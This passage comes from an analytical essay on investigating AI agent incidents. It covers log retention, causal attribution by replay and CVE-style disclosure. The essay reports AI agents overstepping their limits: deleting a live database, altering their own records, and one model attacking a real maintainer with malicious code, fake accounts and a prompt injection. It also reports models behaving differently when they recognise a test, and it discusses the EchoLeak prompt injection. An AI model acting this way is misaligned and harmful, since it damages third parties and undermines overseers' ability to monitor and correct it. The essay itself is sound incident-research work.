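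| Record of the token's creation and permissions | Railway and PocketOS | Two accounts that disagree |
| Earlier tests of the safeguards that failed | Cursor and Railway | Nothing |

The last row is based on Crane's account, in which Railway's chief executive replied that the deletion should have been impossible and added, "We have evals for this." An investigator would want to see those tests, because a test that passed just before a failure may itself be faulty.

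When an agent uses a web browser, its logs may show only that it clicked at a certain point on the screen. Pustozerova and colleagues would like reports to identify what the agent clicked, such as an "approve" button. For a hotel booking, this means keeping the page as the agent saw it, since the hotel may have redesigned its site by the time anyone investigates.

### Personal data and trade secrets

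The full trace of the Lisbon booking might include the consultant's passport number, card details and emails from colleagues. Sidhu and colleagues would require either users' informed consent or rigorous anonymisation before a company monitors such data. The consultant's consent wouldn't cover the colleagues, and anonymisation can destroy evidence. Someone investigating a booking for the wrong week needs the real dates, and an automatic filter that removes emails would also remove any prompt injection inside them. Sidhu and colleagues also cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from anonymised data.

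Companies should store the complete trace securely and redact the copy that goes into a report. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different versions for public release, for people trying to reproduce the incident, and for court cases. Keeping the full trace means storing more personal data that could be stolen, and European data-protection law requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need. A fixed deletion date and a record of everyone who opens the trace would make the storage easier to justify.

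A company can protect trade secrets by leaving the scaffolding code and system prompt out of the report, since few readers need to see them. It can instead include a hash of the system prompt, a short string calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. If an investigator later asks for the prompt, the investigator can use the hash to check whether the company has supplied the original. For the most sensitive material, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators examine the model at the developer's premises or through a restricted connection.

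Companies have good reasons to want this protection. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident just to make the target disclose confidential information in its report, and that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, as has happened under the Biological Weapons Convention. But confidentiality should only limit who can see a record. If developers could delete logs because they contained trade secrets, they could avoid having to explain an incident.

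### Free text and fixed categories

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend leaving narrative text out of standardised reports to protect privacy. They prefer fixed categories, each broad enough to cover a fair number of incidents. Researchers can easily count the incidents in each category, and a fixed category can't accidentally contain a customer's name.

But categories can also be wrong, and a reader who has only the categories can't tell. The OECD monitor's entry on PocketOS lists "real estate" as one of the industries involved, although the company's customers mostly rent out cars. The mistake may have come from the entry's AI-written summary, which calls PocketOS a "rental management platform".

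Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list of AI techniques written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Their own template is already slightly outdated. Its options for a system's intended use include facial recognition, hiring and medical diagnosis, but a coding agent would have to go under "content generation" or "other".

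Reporters should therefore describe the event in their own words, and trained staff at the receiving body should assign the categories. Dixon and Frase similarly favour combining multiple-choice answers with a written description. Keeping the original description allows staff to recode old reports when the categories change. The public version could use categories alone where the text would expose someone. Even categories can identify those involved, as "database deletion, car rental software, April 2026" identifies PocketOS.

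### How long to keep logs, and where

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own tests on 20 July, 73 days after its agents first tried to reach the internet. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost all logs from before 20 June, including those of the first message board. Anthropic took about two months to detect that its model had sent a false tip to the police.

The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which would have been enough in both cases. This requirement applies to high-risk systems, so the postponement of the rules for those systems delays it too, and it would not cover most coding agents. Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that the Act doesn't specify entries for tool calls, memory or delegation, and that six months may be too short if an attacker gradually plants instructions in an agent's memory.

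Six months is still a reasonable default for keeping logs from any agent that can act on outside systems. Ezell and colleagues would keep logs longer when harm is more likely or could be worse, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account. Companies should keep the history of an agent's memory for as long as they keep the memory itself. Once someone reports an incident, each company should suspend deletion of anything related to it.

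Storage costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle. Suppose the travel company's agent sends 3 million commands a month, and each command with its result is 50 kilobytes of text. Six months of logs would total about 900 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Screenshots could make the logs ten or more times larger, but a company of that size could still manage them.

Incidents are harder to investigate when the contract says the developer stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough inquiry may be impossible in such cases, and suggest that strict conditions for granting these contracts could at least reduce misuse. A better condition would require the deployer to keep the logs. The travel company handles all text sent to and from the model, so it can store a copy even if the developer doesn't. The copy would be incomplete if the developer passes on only a summary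 of the model's reasoning, but it would still be very useful to an investigator. Under this condition, a law firm or hospital that chose such a contract to protect its clients would keep the records on its own systems.

Agents have altered some of their own records, so companies must keep logs where the agents cannot reach them. The scaffolding should send each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones, and the agent should have no login for it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend formats that make tampering detectable. One common method is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that a later change to any entry breaks the chain. These measures don't help if the agent takes actions that the scaffolding never logs, or if an attacker feeds false information into the log.

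A second set of records, held by another company, is the best check on both problems. OpenAI and Hugging Face found a probable match within a day of comparing evidence. Such comparisons are slower when the computers' clocks disagree, a difficulty Pustozerova and colleagues mention. The scaffolding could attach a random identifier to every command it sends, and the tool could store that identifier with the result. Investigators could then match the two logs line by line. At PocketOS, this would have worked only if Cursor had been able to tag a command that the agent wrote for itself.

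### Records held by tool providers

The other company often has no duty to keep evidence. The AI Act's logging rules apply to companies that provide or use the AI system, and the airline in the Lisbon booking does neither. Railway published its evidence while facing public criticism from a customer, and Hugging Face did so after a break-in, but an airline has little reason to spend a day of an engineer's time on one passenger's wrong date.

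Deployers can reduce their dependence on such companies. For actions that are hard to reverse, the scaffolding can save the tool's state before and after the command, along with its full reply. A screenshot of the booking page is very easy to save. But the scaffolding can't capture what happens inside the airline's systems, and in the PocketOS incident only Railway could see that offsite copies had survived.

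Large deployers can insist on access to records in their contracts, but a firm the size of PocketOS usually has to accept a hosting company's standard terms. A narrow legal duty would help more. The law could require a tool provider that receives written notice of an incident to preserve the relevant logs for, say, 90 days. The provider would not have to analyse the logs, and would hand them over only if an investigator with legal authority asked. This would cost the provider little, though somebody would have to screen out frivolous requests.

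## Working out causes when several components contributed

The full report on an agent incident has a field for suspected contributing factors. After the PocketOS deletion, each party could have named another party's component in that field and been partly right. Before anyone agrees on the cause, reporters need a way to list several suspected causes and state how sure they are of each. Drug safety staff face the same problem when a patient who takes five drugs has a bad reaction.

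### Roles and grades in drug safety

Drug companies and regulators exchange case reports in E2B, an electronic format from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The reporter gives every drug a role. A suspect drug may have caused the reaction. An interacting drug may have caused it in combination with another drug or a food. A concomitant drug is one the patient was taking but nobody suspects. ICH (2013) calls for at least one suspect in every spontaneous report (one sent in outside a study) and counts all interacting drugs as suspects. A report can therefore name several suspects without ranking them.

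A fourth role, "drug not administered", covers cases such as a patient who never received a prescribed drug. Agent reports need an equivalent because the most important component is sometimes a missing check.

Many assessors use the WHO-UMC scale to express how likely it is that a drug was involved, which the roles don't show. The scale comes from the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden. Assessors weigh the evidence and choose one of six grades. The table gives the main criteria and suggests how each grade could apply to a component of an agent.

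| Grade | Main criteria for a drug | Possible equivalent for an agent's component |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other drug or disease explains the reaction; it eases when the patient stops the drug and, if a test is needed, returns on restarting | The harm becomes rarer in replays when investigators change the component, and returns when they put it back |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; other explanations unlikely; the reaction eases on stopping | The trace shows how the component contributed, and a few replays support it |
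| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another drug or a disease could also explain the reaction | The trace fits, but nobody has run a replay |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing; other explanations plausible | Changing the component makes little difference, alone or together with others |
| Conditional | Assessors are waiting for more data | Another company still has to send its records |
| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can complete it | A company has deleted the records |

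The last column leaves out the rule that a drug reaction is "certain" only if no other drug or disease could explain it, because an incident with several contributing factors would rarely meet that condition. A company could grade every component "possible" in its first report and revise the grades as records arrive.

The Naranjo score, which clinical pharmacologists in Toronto published in 1981, replaces some of this judgement with arithmetic. The assessor answers ten questions about one drug. Three carry up to 2 points each: whether the reaction came after the drug, whether it reappeared when the patient took the drug again, and whether anything else could have caused it. The other seven carry up to 1 point each and cover topics including earlier reports, the effect of stopping the drug and the effect of a placebo. Some answers subtract a point. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5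 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

Assessors who rely on judgement alone often disagree. When the Toronto team tested its score, two physicians and four pharmacists first graded 63 suspected reactions without it, and any two of them chose the same grade in 38% to 63% of cases. With the score, they agreed in 83% to 92%. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.21–0.40 to 0.69–0.86. Five senior French experts who later judged 150 cases without a score reached a kappa of only about 0.2. By 2008 there were 34 methods for assessing drug causality, and specialists still don't agree on the best one. Even when assessors using the same score agree, they can all be wrong.

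The Naranjo score is a poor model for agent incident reports because a second cause lowers the score of the first. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner starts an antibiotic that strengthens its effect, and then bleeds. The antibiotic gets 1 point for earlier reports of this reaction, 2 for timing, 1 because the bleeding eased after the patient stopped taking it, and 1 for a test that confirmed the bleeding. But the blood thinner could have caused the bleeding by itself, so the antibiotic loses a point and scores 4, or "possible". Without another possible cause, it would have gained 2 points instead and scored 7, or "probable". E2B handles this case better because the reporter marks both drugs as interacting. An agent incident report should use roles such as "interacting" and grades such as "probable", without calculating the grades from a points total.

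### Replaying the task with one part changed

The strongest evidence on whether a drug caused harm often comes from stopping it and, more rarely, starting it again. Doctors usually can't restart a drug that nearly killed somebody, but investigators can let an agent delete a copy of a database as many times as their budget allows.

To test whether a component contributed to the harm, investigators rebuild the files, accounts and tools as they were before the incident, give the agent the same task, change that component and count how often the harm recurs. Then they put the original component back and check that the harm returns. They also have to choose where to start the replay. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) holds the earlier steps fixed and changes only what the model reads at one decision, because a complete rerun may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. But starting late hides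 any effect the change would have had on earlier steps. For example, a clearer instruction can't help much if the replay begins after the agent has settled on a plan.

Suppose an agent has deleted a company's live database, and investigators replay the whole task 50 times in each of five set-ups.

| Set-up | Deletions in 50 replays | Fewer than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | – |
| Different model | 18 | 2 (10%) |
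| Clearer instruction | 10 | 10 (50%) |
| Added confirmation step | 1 | 19 (95%) |
| Narrower access rights | 0 | 20 (100%) |

The deletion needed a model that chose it, access rights that allowed it and the absence of anyone to say no. Removing any one of these prevents many of the same deletions, so the table counts those deletions several times. As a result, the reductions add up to 51 deletions when there were only 20 to prevent, and the percentages add up to 255. The last column therefore can't be read as shares of blame, with the access rights most to blame and the model hardly at all.

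The reductions can also add up to far less than the total harm. Suppose the agent could have found the password it used in either of two files. Investigators remove the first copy and see 20 deletions, then restore it, remove the second copy and see 20 again. Removing either copy alone makes no difference, but removing both would have prevented all the deletions.

The figures also depend on which replacement is used. If the second model has the same flaw as the first, swapping them reveals little about either. With 50 runs each, the difference between 20 and 18 could easily be due to chance. The second model's true deletion rate could be about 23 percentage points lower than the first's or 15 points higher. Even the 0 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so it doesn't show that narrower access is better than a confirmation step.

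*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides credit among interacting steps using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that introduces the factors in every possible order and averages what each one adds. Suppose either of two safeguards alone prevents all 20 deletions. Whichever is introduced first gets all the credit, so each averages 10. If an investigator then thinks of a third safeguard that works equally well, each gets 6.7. The share of each original safeguard has dropped from a half to a third, although nothing about the incident has changed. Shapley values may help engineers decide where to look, but investigators shouldn't report them as anyone's percentage of the cause.

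The report should give the counts, the exact change in each set-up and the point where the replays began. In this example, the access rights and the instruction would be interacting factors, and the confirmation step would be an absent factor. The model would remain a possible cause because it initiated the deletion of the database. The company that lost its data should narrow the access rights and add the confirmation step, whichever model it uses. The model's developer has a different problem, because other customers may be running the same model without a confirmation step.

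### How the AI Security Institute replayed its own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most thorough replays of a real agent incident so far. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber test on 28 July 2026. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately enabled, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

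In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the obvious explanation for the attack, that Mythos 5 took the maintainer for a simulation. If that was the cause, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Long-running agents write summaries of their own work when they run out of room for the full record. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no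 part in the exercise. They then let the model continue offline for up to 50 turns, with a simulator producing the tools' replies. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added information, from no facts to 16.

Given all 16 facts, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers asked it directly, it needed about four facts to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. After they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

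So a false belief about the maintainer can't be the whole explanation. The drop from 25 to 3 suggests that an explicit prohibition would have helped a great deal, but it doesn't make the missing prohibition "88% of the cause", just as the clearer instruction wasn't half the cause in the invented example. The original summary also described real people with words like "persona" and "sim". The researchers replaced these with neutral words in every replay, so the attack evidently didn't depend on them, but without a replay that kept the original words, we can't tell whether they made it more likely.

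These replays also started after Mythos 5 had chosen its target and prepared its code, so they reveal little about why it turned to the maintainer. A second experiment partly fills this gap. The team put eight models through 100 simulated cyber exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or less.

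Here, unlike in the invented example, changing the model seems to matter enormously. But some of the newer models may have attacked less because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether those models would behave better outside a test. GPT-6 Astra has a different problem, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tools' replies were fabricated.

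The experiments varied the model and the information it had, but not AISI's own decisions. Mythos 5 couldn't have reached a real maintainer without internet access, and it doesn't take 50 replays to establish that. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the shared failure in this and similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta was that "they weren't being monitored". AISI accepts much of this, and treats the model's alignment as one of several contributing causes. A cause field that contained only the experimental results would have made Mythos 5 look like the only cause.

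### Asking a model to find the failing step

Replaying a failed run takes time and requires rebuilding its environment. Giving the run's log to a model and asking what went wrong would take much less work. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test of this approach, the Who&When dataset. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and the task is to name the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

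One study defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. When a log contains more than one, the study labels only the earliest. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading logs and applying the definition, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. The best automated method in 2025 identified the agent that made the decisive error 53.5% of the time and the step where it occurred 14.2% of the time.

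Models have since improved a great deal. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on part of the same dataset.

| Who&When logs | Best at naming the step | Best at naming the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Short, about 9 steps | GPT-5.6 Terra, 52.4% | Opus 5, 66.7% |
| Long, about 29 steps | Opus 4.8, 39.3% | Opus 5, 82.1% |

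The percentages are consistent with a test of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, which is too few for the order of the leading models to mean much. Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activations contain more information than their answers. With the best prompt, Qwen 7B named the right step in 14% of the short logs, but a simple classifier trained on its activations found it in 48%, so quick improvement may be possible.

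A model that picks the wrong step in about half of nine-step logs isn't accurate enough to fill in the cause field of an incident report. Some logs may also be much longer, since an agent that books a flight might take dozens of steps.

Experts can reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps several experts' labels for each log. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) recommends identifying a set of contributors instead of a single responsible point, which would suit incident reports much better. Some tests are also easy to pass without understanding the failure. According to research that Canale and Soulis (2026) cite in *ReplayRCA*, always naming the last step would be right in 67% to 96% of cases on existing tests. In a real investigation, the last step is often the least informative. Shah argues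 that the step that carries out the harm is usually not the one where the agent decided on it. For example, an agent may pay for a hotel in the wrong week because of a mistake it made with the calendar twenty steps earlier.

Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis of a failed run by testing whether its proposed fix works. They use a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A model reads the log of a failed run, picks a step and proposes a different action. The researchers restore the shop to the moment before that step, substitute the new action and let the original agent continue from there. They do this five times, and another five times with the agent's original action as a control. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

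Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. For 5 of the failures, no model found a repair, and the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. The placebo correction was small because the researchers had chosen failures from which the agent almost never recovered by itself. It would matter far more for the invented database agent, which does no damage in 60% of its runs, because rerunning that agent unchanged would look like a successful repair more often than not.

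A change that repairs a failed run doesn't necessarily correct the original cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. For example, looking up the refund policy at step 40 may rescue a run that went wrong at step 12. This may not matter to a company that wants to fix its agent, but an incident report should state whether the investigators found the original cause or a successful repair.

For now, models are most useful for suggesting where to look. According to Canale and Soulis's summary, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that complete traces and environments that can be rerun improve attribution. An investigator could ask a model for five steps that might have caused the harm and replay each one.

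### When a replay can mislead

A replay can mislead investigators if the saved copy of the incident is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should test the claim by replay, and should first measure how closely the replay matches the original. They saved a simulated task at 24 points and restored it, using a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies always behaved like one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies omitted the position of the random-number generator that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers restored that as well, all 24 matched the original.

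The final outcome of the task never differed, so comparing outcomes wouldn't have revealed the problem. Investigators should first replay the incident unchanged and compare the result with the original trace, rather than trust replays because they agree with each other. If the harm never recurs in 50 unchanged replays, probably either the replay setup lacks something important or the incident was rare.

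The model may also have changed, since developers update and retire models, sometimes within months. A replay on the successor tests a different component, so the developer should keep the exact version available until the investigation ends. Even then, a model that runs on the developer's servers may respond differently to the same input, which is another reason to compare rates over many runs.

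Replays are harder when the incident involved a live service. An airline won't let investigators make and cancel 250 real bookings, and a hosting company may already have repaired the fault, as Railway had within a week. Investigators then have to simulate the service using only what they know about it. If they had assumed that Railway's API delayed deletions as its website did, the PocketOS replays would have looked harmless. AISI's experience suggests that capable models may also notice the simulation and act differently.

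Investigators need replays even when an agent appears to give its own reasons, because those reasons may not explain what it did. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. An investigator who read only the trace would probably have written "believed the target was simulated" in the cause field, but the replays show that correcting the belief didn't stop the attack. The researchers suspect that training had favoured conclusions that allow a task to continue, but they couldn't test this because they lacked details of the training.

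Failures that occur only when several factors combine are the hardest to find. Testing every combination of four changes takes 16 set-ups, or 800 runs at 50 each, and ten changes take 1,024 set-ups and more than 51,000 runs. Investigators will have to choose combinations that the trace makes plausible, such as two places where the agent could have found the same password. When many agents contribute, replaying one of them alone may not reproduce the failure. For example, a single OpenAI agent replayed with an empty message board would not have the credentials that another agent had posted there.

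### Causal contribution and legal fault

Researchers use "responsible" in a technical sense, separate from whether somebody should pay for the damage. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a step is causally responsible for a failure if replacing it with at least one of several alternatives turns the failure into a success. The definition draws on a theory of causation by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

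Legal fault usually depends on what a party had a duty to do, what it could have foreseen, whether it took reasonable care and what its contracts promised. Replays can help answer some of these questions, but the counts alone can't settle any of them. In the invented example, a clearer instruction halved the deletions, yet few people would call a user negligent for writing an ordinary, slightly vague request. Narrower access rights prevented every deletion, but the hosting company may already have offered them. The original model's developer looks almost irrelevant in the table, but it could still be at fault if its own tests had revealed the habit and it had warned nobody.

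The same gap affects laws that use causal language, such as SB 53's exception for harms to which the model did not materially contribute. A replay can indicate whether the harm would have been less likely with a different model, but a regulator or court has to decide how large a difference is material. The choice of replacement model would be worth arguing over, because a developer could make its own model seem not to have contributed by comparing it with an equally unsafe one.

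An incident form should ask which components contributed and how strong the evidence is, and have no field for fault. It should use the word "contributed" instead of "caused", because a company that reads "cause" as an admission of liability will list other companies' components and leave out its own. A doctor can report a suspect drug without admitting to a bad prescription, and a travel company should likewise be able to report its own missing confirmation step without admitting liability.

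## Coordinating fixes to shared components, as the CVE system does

An agent incident may involve a component that many other agents use. Suppose a travel company's agent leaks a consultant's diary because another company's calendar connector accepts requests from strangers. The travel company can stop using the connector, but only the connector's maker can fix it for everyone else. If the flaw becomes public before the maker fixes it, attackers can exploit it against every agent that depends on the connector.

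Software companies already coordinate fixes to shared components using a procedure built around the CVE identifier, a public number assigned to a single flaw. This procedure works well for tools and scaffolding but less well for models, because a model's unwanted behaviors rarely have a single fix.

### From private report to public record

The researcher who finds the connector's flaw normally tells its maker privately. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a numbering authority then assigns the flaw an identifier. Many of these authorities are software companies that cover their own products. Others include open-source foundations, researchers and national response teams.

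The authority whose remit fits best, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. This lets a company decide whether its own product has a flaw, which is a conflict of interest. Once the flaw is public, a supervising body must decide whether it qualifies as a flaw if the maker refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours. If the body decides that it does, it has up to 72 more hours to get another authority to assign an identifier. While the flaw is still secret, a researcher whose report the maker rejects has to use a dispute procedure.

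The maker and the researcher usually keep quiet while the maker works on a repair, a period known as the embargo. On an agreed date, the maker releases the repair and an advisory, the researcher publishes the findings, and the numbering authority publishes the CVE record. The record should appear within 24 hours of the announcement and must appear within 72 hours. It must name a product, give the type of flaw, describe the flaw in prose and cite a public source.

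Other organisations add to the record later. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, can add its own severity score from 0 to 10, and CISA can note whether it knows of any attacks.

### One flaw or several

To decide how many identifiers to assign, numbering authorities mainly ask whether engineers could fix one problem without fixing the other.

| Situation | Identifiers |
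|---|---|
| Engineers can fix two problems separately | Two |
| Two conditions make a product vulnerable only in combination | One |
| Nobody is sure whether separate fixes are possible | One |
| Several products contain the same faulty code | One, which they share |
| Several products make the same mistake in their own code | One each |
| Products use a shared specification insecurely, though a secure way exists | One for each insecure product |
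| The shared specification allows no secure use | One, for the specification |

The last two rows matter for agents because agents often reach their tools through shared protocols. If a protocol lets tools require a login, each tool that doesn't require one has its own flaw. The flaw is in the protocol itself if it gives tools no way to require a login.

If a CVE numbering authority finds a flaw in a component it uses, and the component's maker is also a numbering authority, it must tell the maker and give it the first chance to assign a CVE ID. Agent deployers should have the same duty towards any toolmaker, whether or not it is a numbering authority, because many toolmakers will be small firms that have never heard of the CVE Program.

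### When many companies need the fix

An embargo is harder to keep when hundreds of companies have to prepare for the release. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, covers these cases in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). In FIRST's terms, the connector's maker is upstream, the travel companies are downstream, and makers of rival connectors are peers. FIRST recommends that companies keep an inventory of the components they use and agree on contacts before anything goes wrong. If several coordinators get involved, one should lead.

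When developers fix a flaw without involving the makers of similar software, that software can stay vulnerable for years. The httpoxy flaw, which affected many web server programs, was found in 2001 and rediscovered repeatedly, but nobody investigated it widely until 2016, when attackers were using it and it received 14 CVE identifiers. Similarly, one program for looking up internet addresses had a defence in 1999 that many others lacked until a researcher demonstrated a practical attack in 2008.

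But telling everyone is impractical. *Multiparty CVD*, a guide from the long-established coordination centre CERT/CC, warns that a coordinator will almost certainly miss some downstream company or keep others waiting after their fixes are ready. A leak also becomes more likely as more companies are told. If each company had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking the news, the risk of a leak would be about 2% with 20 companies and about 86% with 2,000.

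One compromise is to announce when a fix will be released without giving details of the flaw. On 28 April 2016, the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, said they would release fixes for serious flaws on 3 May. The announcement gave users five days to arrange staff and testing while revealing very little to attackers.

Makers of agent tools will have particular trouble finding their downstream users. An agent with a command line can use a service whose owner has never dealt with the agent's deployer, as Cursor's agent did with Railway. If incident reports listed the tools each agent used, coordinators would gradually learn who depends on which tools.

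### EchoLeak from report to fix

EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let an attacker extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by hiding an instruction in an email, went through this procedure almost as intended. Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found it. The dates below come from *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Fortune (2025), and the CVE record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces in full.

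| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim Labs builds a working demonstration and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| 9 April | Microsoft, as numbering authority, reserves CVE-2025-32711 |
| April | Microsoft tries a first fix |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems and deploys a fix on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes its advisory and the CVE record, and Aim Labs its research |
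| 14 June | CISA notes no known exploitation |

Customers didn't have to do anything, because Microsoft runs Copilot as an online service. Hosted agents have this advantage over the calendar connector, which thousands of companies would have to update themselves.

The fix still took five months, which Aim's Gruss told Fortune was on the "(very) high side" for such a flaw. Gruss attributed the delay partly to the time Microsoft needed to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them. Aim held back its research until the fix was complete. No customer seems to have been harmed, so the embargo probably worked. A longer one would have been harder to defend, because other companies' products might have had similar flaws and their makers didn't know about this one.

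The public record describes the vulnerability in one sentence, as "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The field for the affected version contains only a dash. Hosted services often have no version number that a customer could check, but the rules also allow dates, and Microsoft gave none for the start or end of the vulnerable period. A company investigating a leak from March 2025 couldn't tell from the record whether Copilot was vulnerable at the time.

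The record also doesn't explain the repair. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and images from outside content, and an option to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. If that was most of the repair, Microsoft mainly restricted what reached the model, and the model may have remained about as likely to follow hidden instructions. The record doesn't mention the model, which Ravia (2025) identifies as GPT-4 in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

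Ravia, who worked on the discovery, counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main attack, yet there is only one identifier. The attack needed a hidden instruction to get past an input filter, a link to get past an output filter, and a trusted Microsoft service to pass the data on. Microsoft could presumably have fixed each weakness separately, which would favour several identifiers. But current rules advise against counting a way around an "inherently imperfect" detector as a flaw, and a filter for prompt injections is plainly imperfect. One identifier is defensible, but other companies can't tell from it which of the three weaknesses to look for in their own products.

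The added data is also hard to use. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 and the NVD scored it 7.5. The scores differ because Microsoft assumed that the attack could reach beyond Copilot and slightly alter data, while the NVD assumed neither. In November 2026, 18 months after the fix, an automated forecast still gave a 7% chance of exploitation. Such forecasts make more sense for software that people install and may not update.

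Classifying flaws by type is also a problem. MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), a catalogue of types of mistake, has a separate entry for prompt injection, but Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a more general type of injection. Anyone who searched for prompt injections by type would miss EchoLeak, the best-known one.

### Failures that fit a CVE, and failures that don't

The CVE Program doesn't exclude AI. Under its rules, numbering authorities must not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and should lean towards assigning one when they can't reach a clear decision. A draft playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers, described in CVE Board minutes, concentrates on prompt injection and on model files that can run hidden code when a program loads them. The group behind it thinks most problems arise in applications that use models, not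 in the models themselves.

Companies already assign identifiers to flaws in agents. Pustozerova and colleagues list ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Reprompt, and a flaw in the tools of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Other agent failures fit the CVE system less well. The verdicts in the table are judgement calls based on the CVE rules.

| Failure | Does it fit a CVE? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
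| Flaws in the package server behind the Hugging Face breach | Yes | JFrog makes the product and can repair it |
| Scaffolding that lets an attacker skip an approval step | Yes | The fault is in one product's code |
| Railway's default token, which covered a whole account | Arguable | Surprising or poorly documented defaults count as flaws, while well-documented ones may not |
| A model that flatters its users | No | It breaks no security policy |
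| A model that sometimes attacks outsiders to finish its task | Badly | The rate depends on the model, the task and the scaffolding, and there may be no patch |
| An agent that can read private files, open outside email and send data out, with every part working as designed | Badly | No single part is faulty |

Flattery is a good example of a model tendency because even the developer was unsure of the cause. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several training changes "which had looked beneficial individually" may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so some tendencies can be fixed quickly. But withdrawing an update also removes its improvements, and it doesn't help if the previous model had the same tendency.

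When a vulnerability comes from a combination of components, it is hard to find an owner for it. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a system as a whole can be vulnerable even when no model in it is. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a numbering authority for one family of programming languages, asks in its checklist whether a change to the affected product could fix the problem. The makers of the email tool and the file store could both fairly answer no. The deployer that joined them could fix it, but if its agent is private, the CVE rules advise against assigning an identifier because the public never had access to the product. That advice would also exclude OpenAI's unreleased research model, regardless of what it did to Hugging Face.

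### Recording flaws that have no patch

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) is the best-known proposal for a broader system. It proposes that outside researchers report AI flaws on a standard form, which would cover safety problems and other unwanted effects as well as security holes. It also proposes shared infrastructure to pass each report to every developer it may concern. This matters because a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules, often works on several companies' models, and under ordinary bug reporting the researcher might tell only one of those companies.

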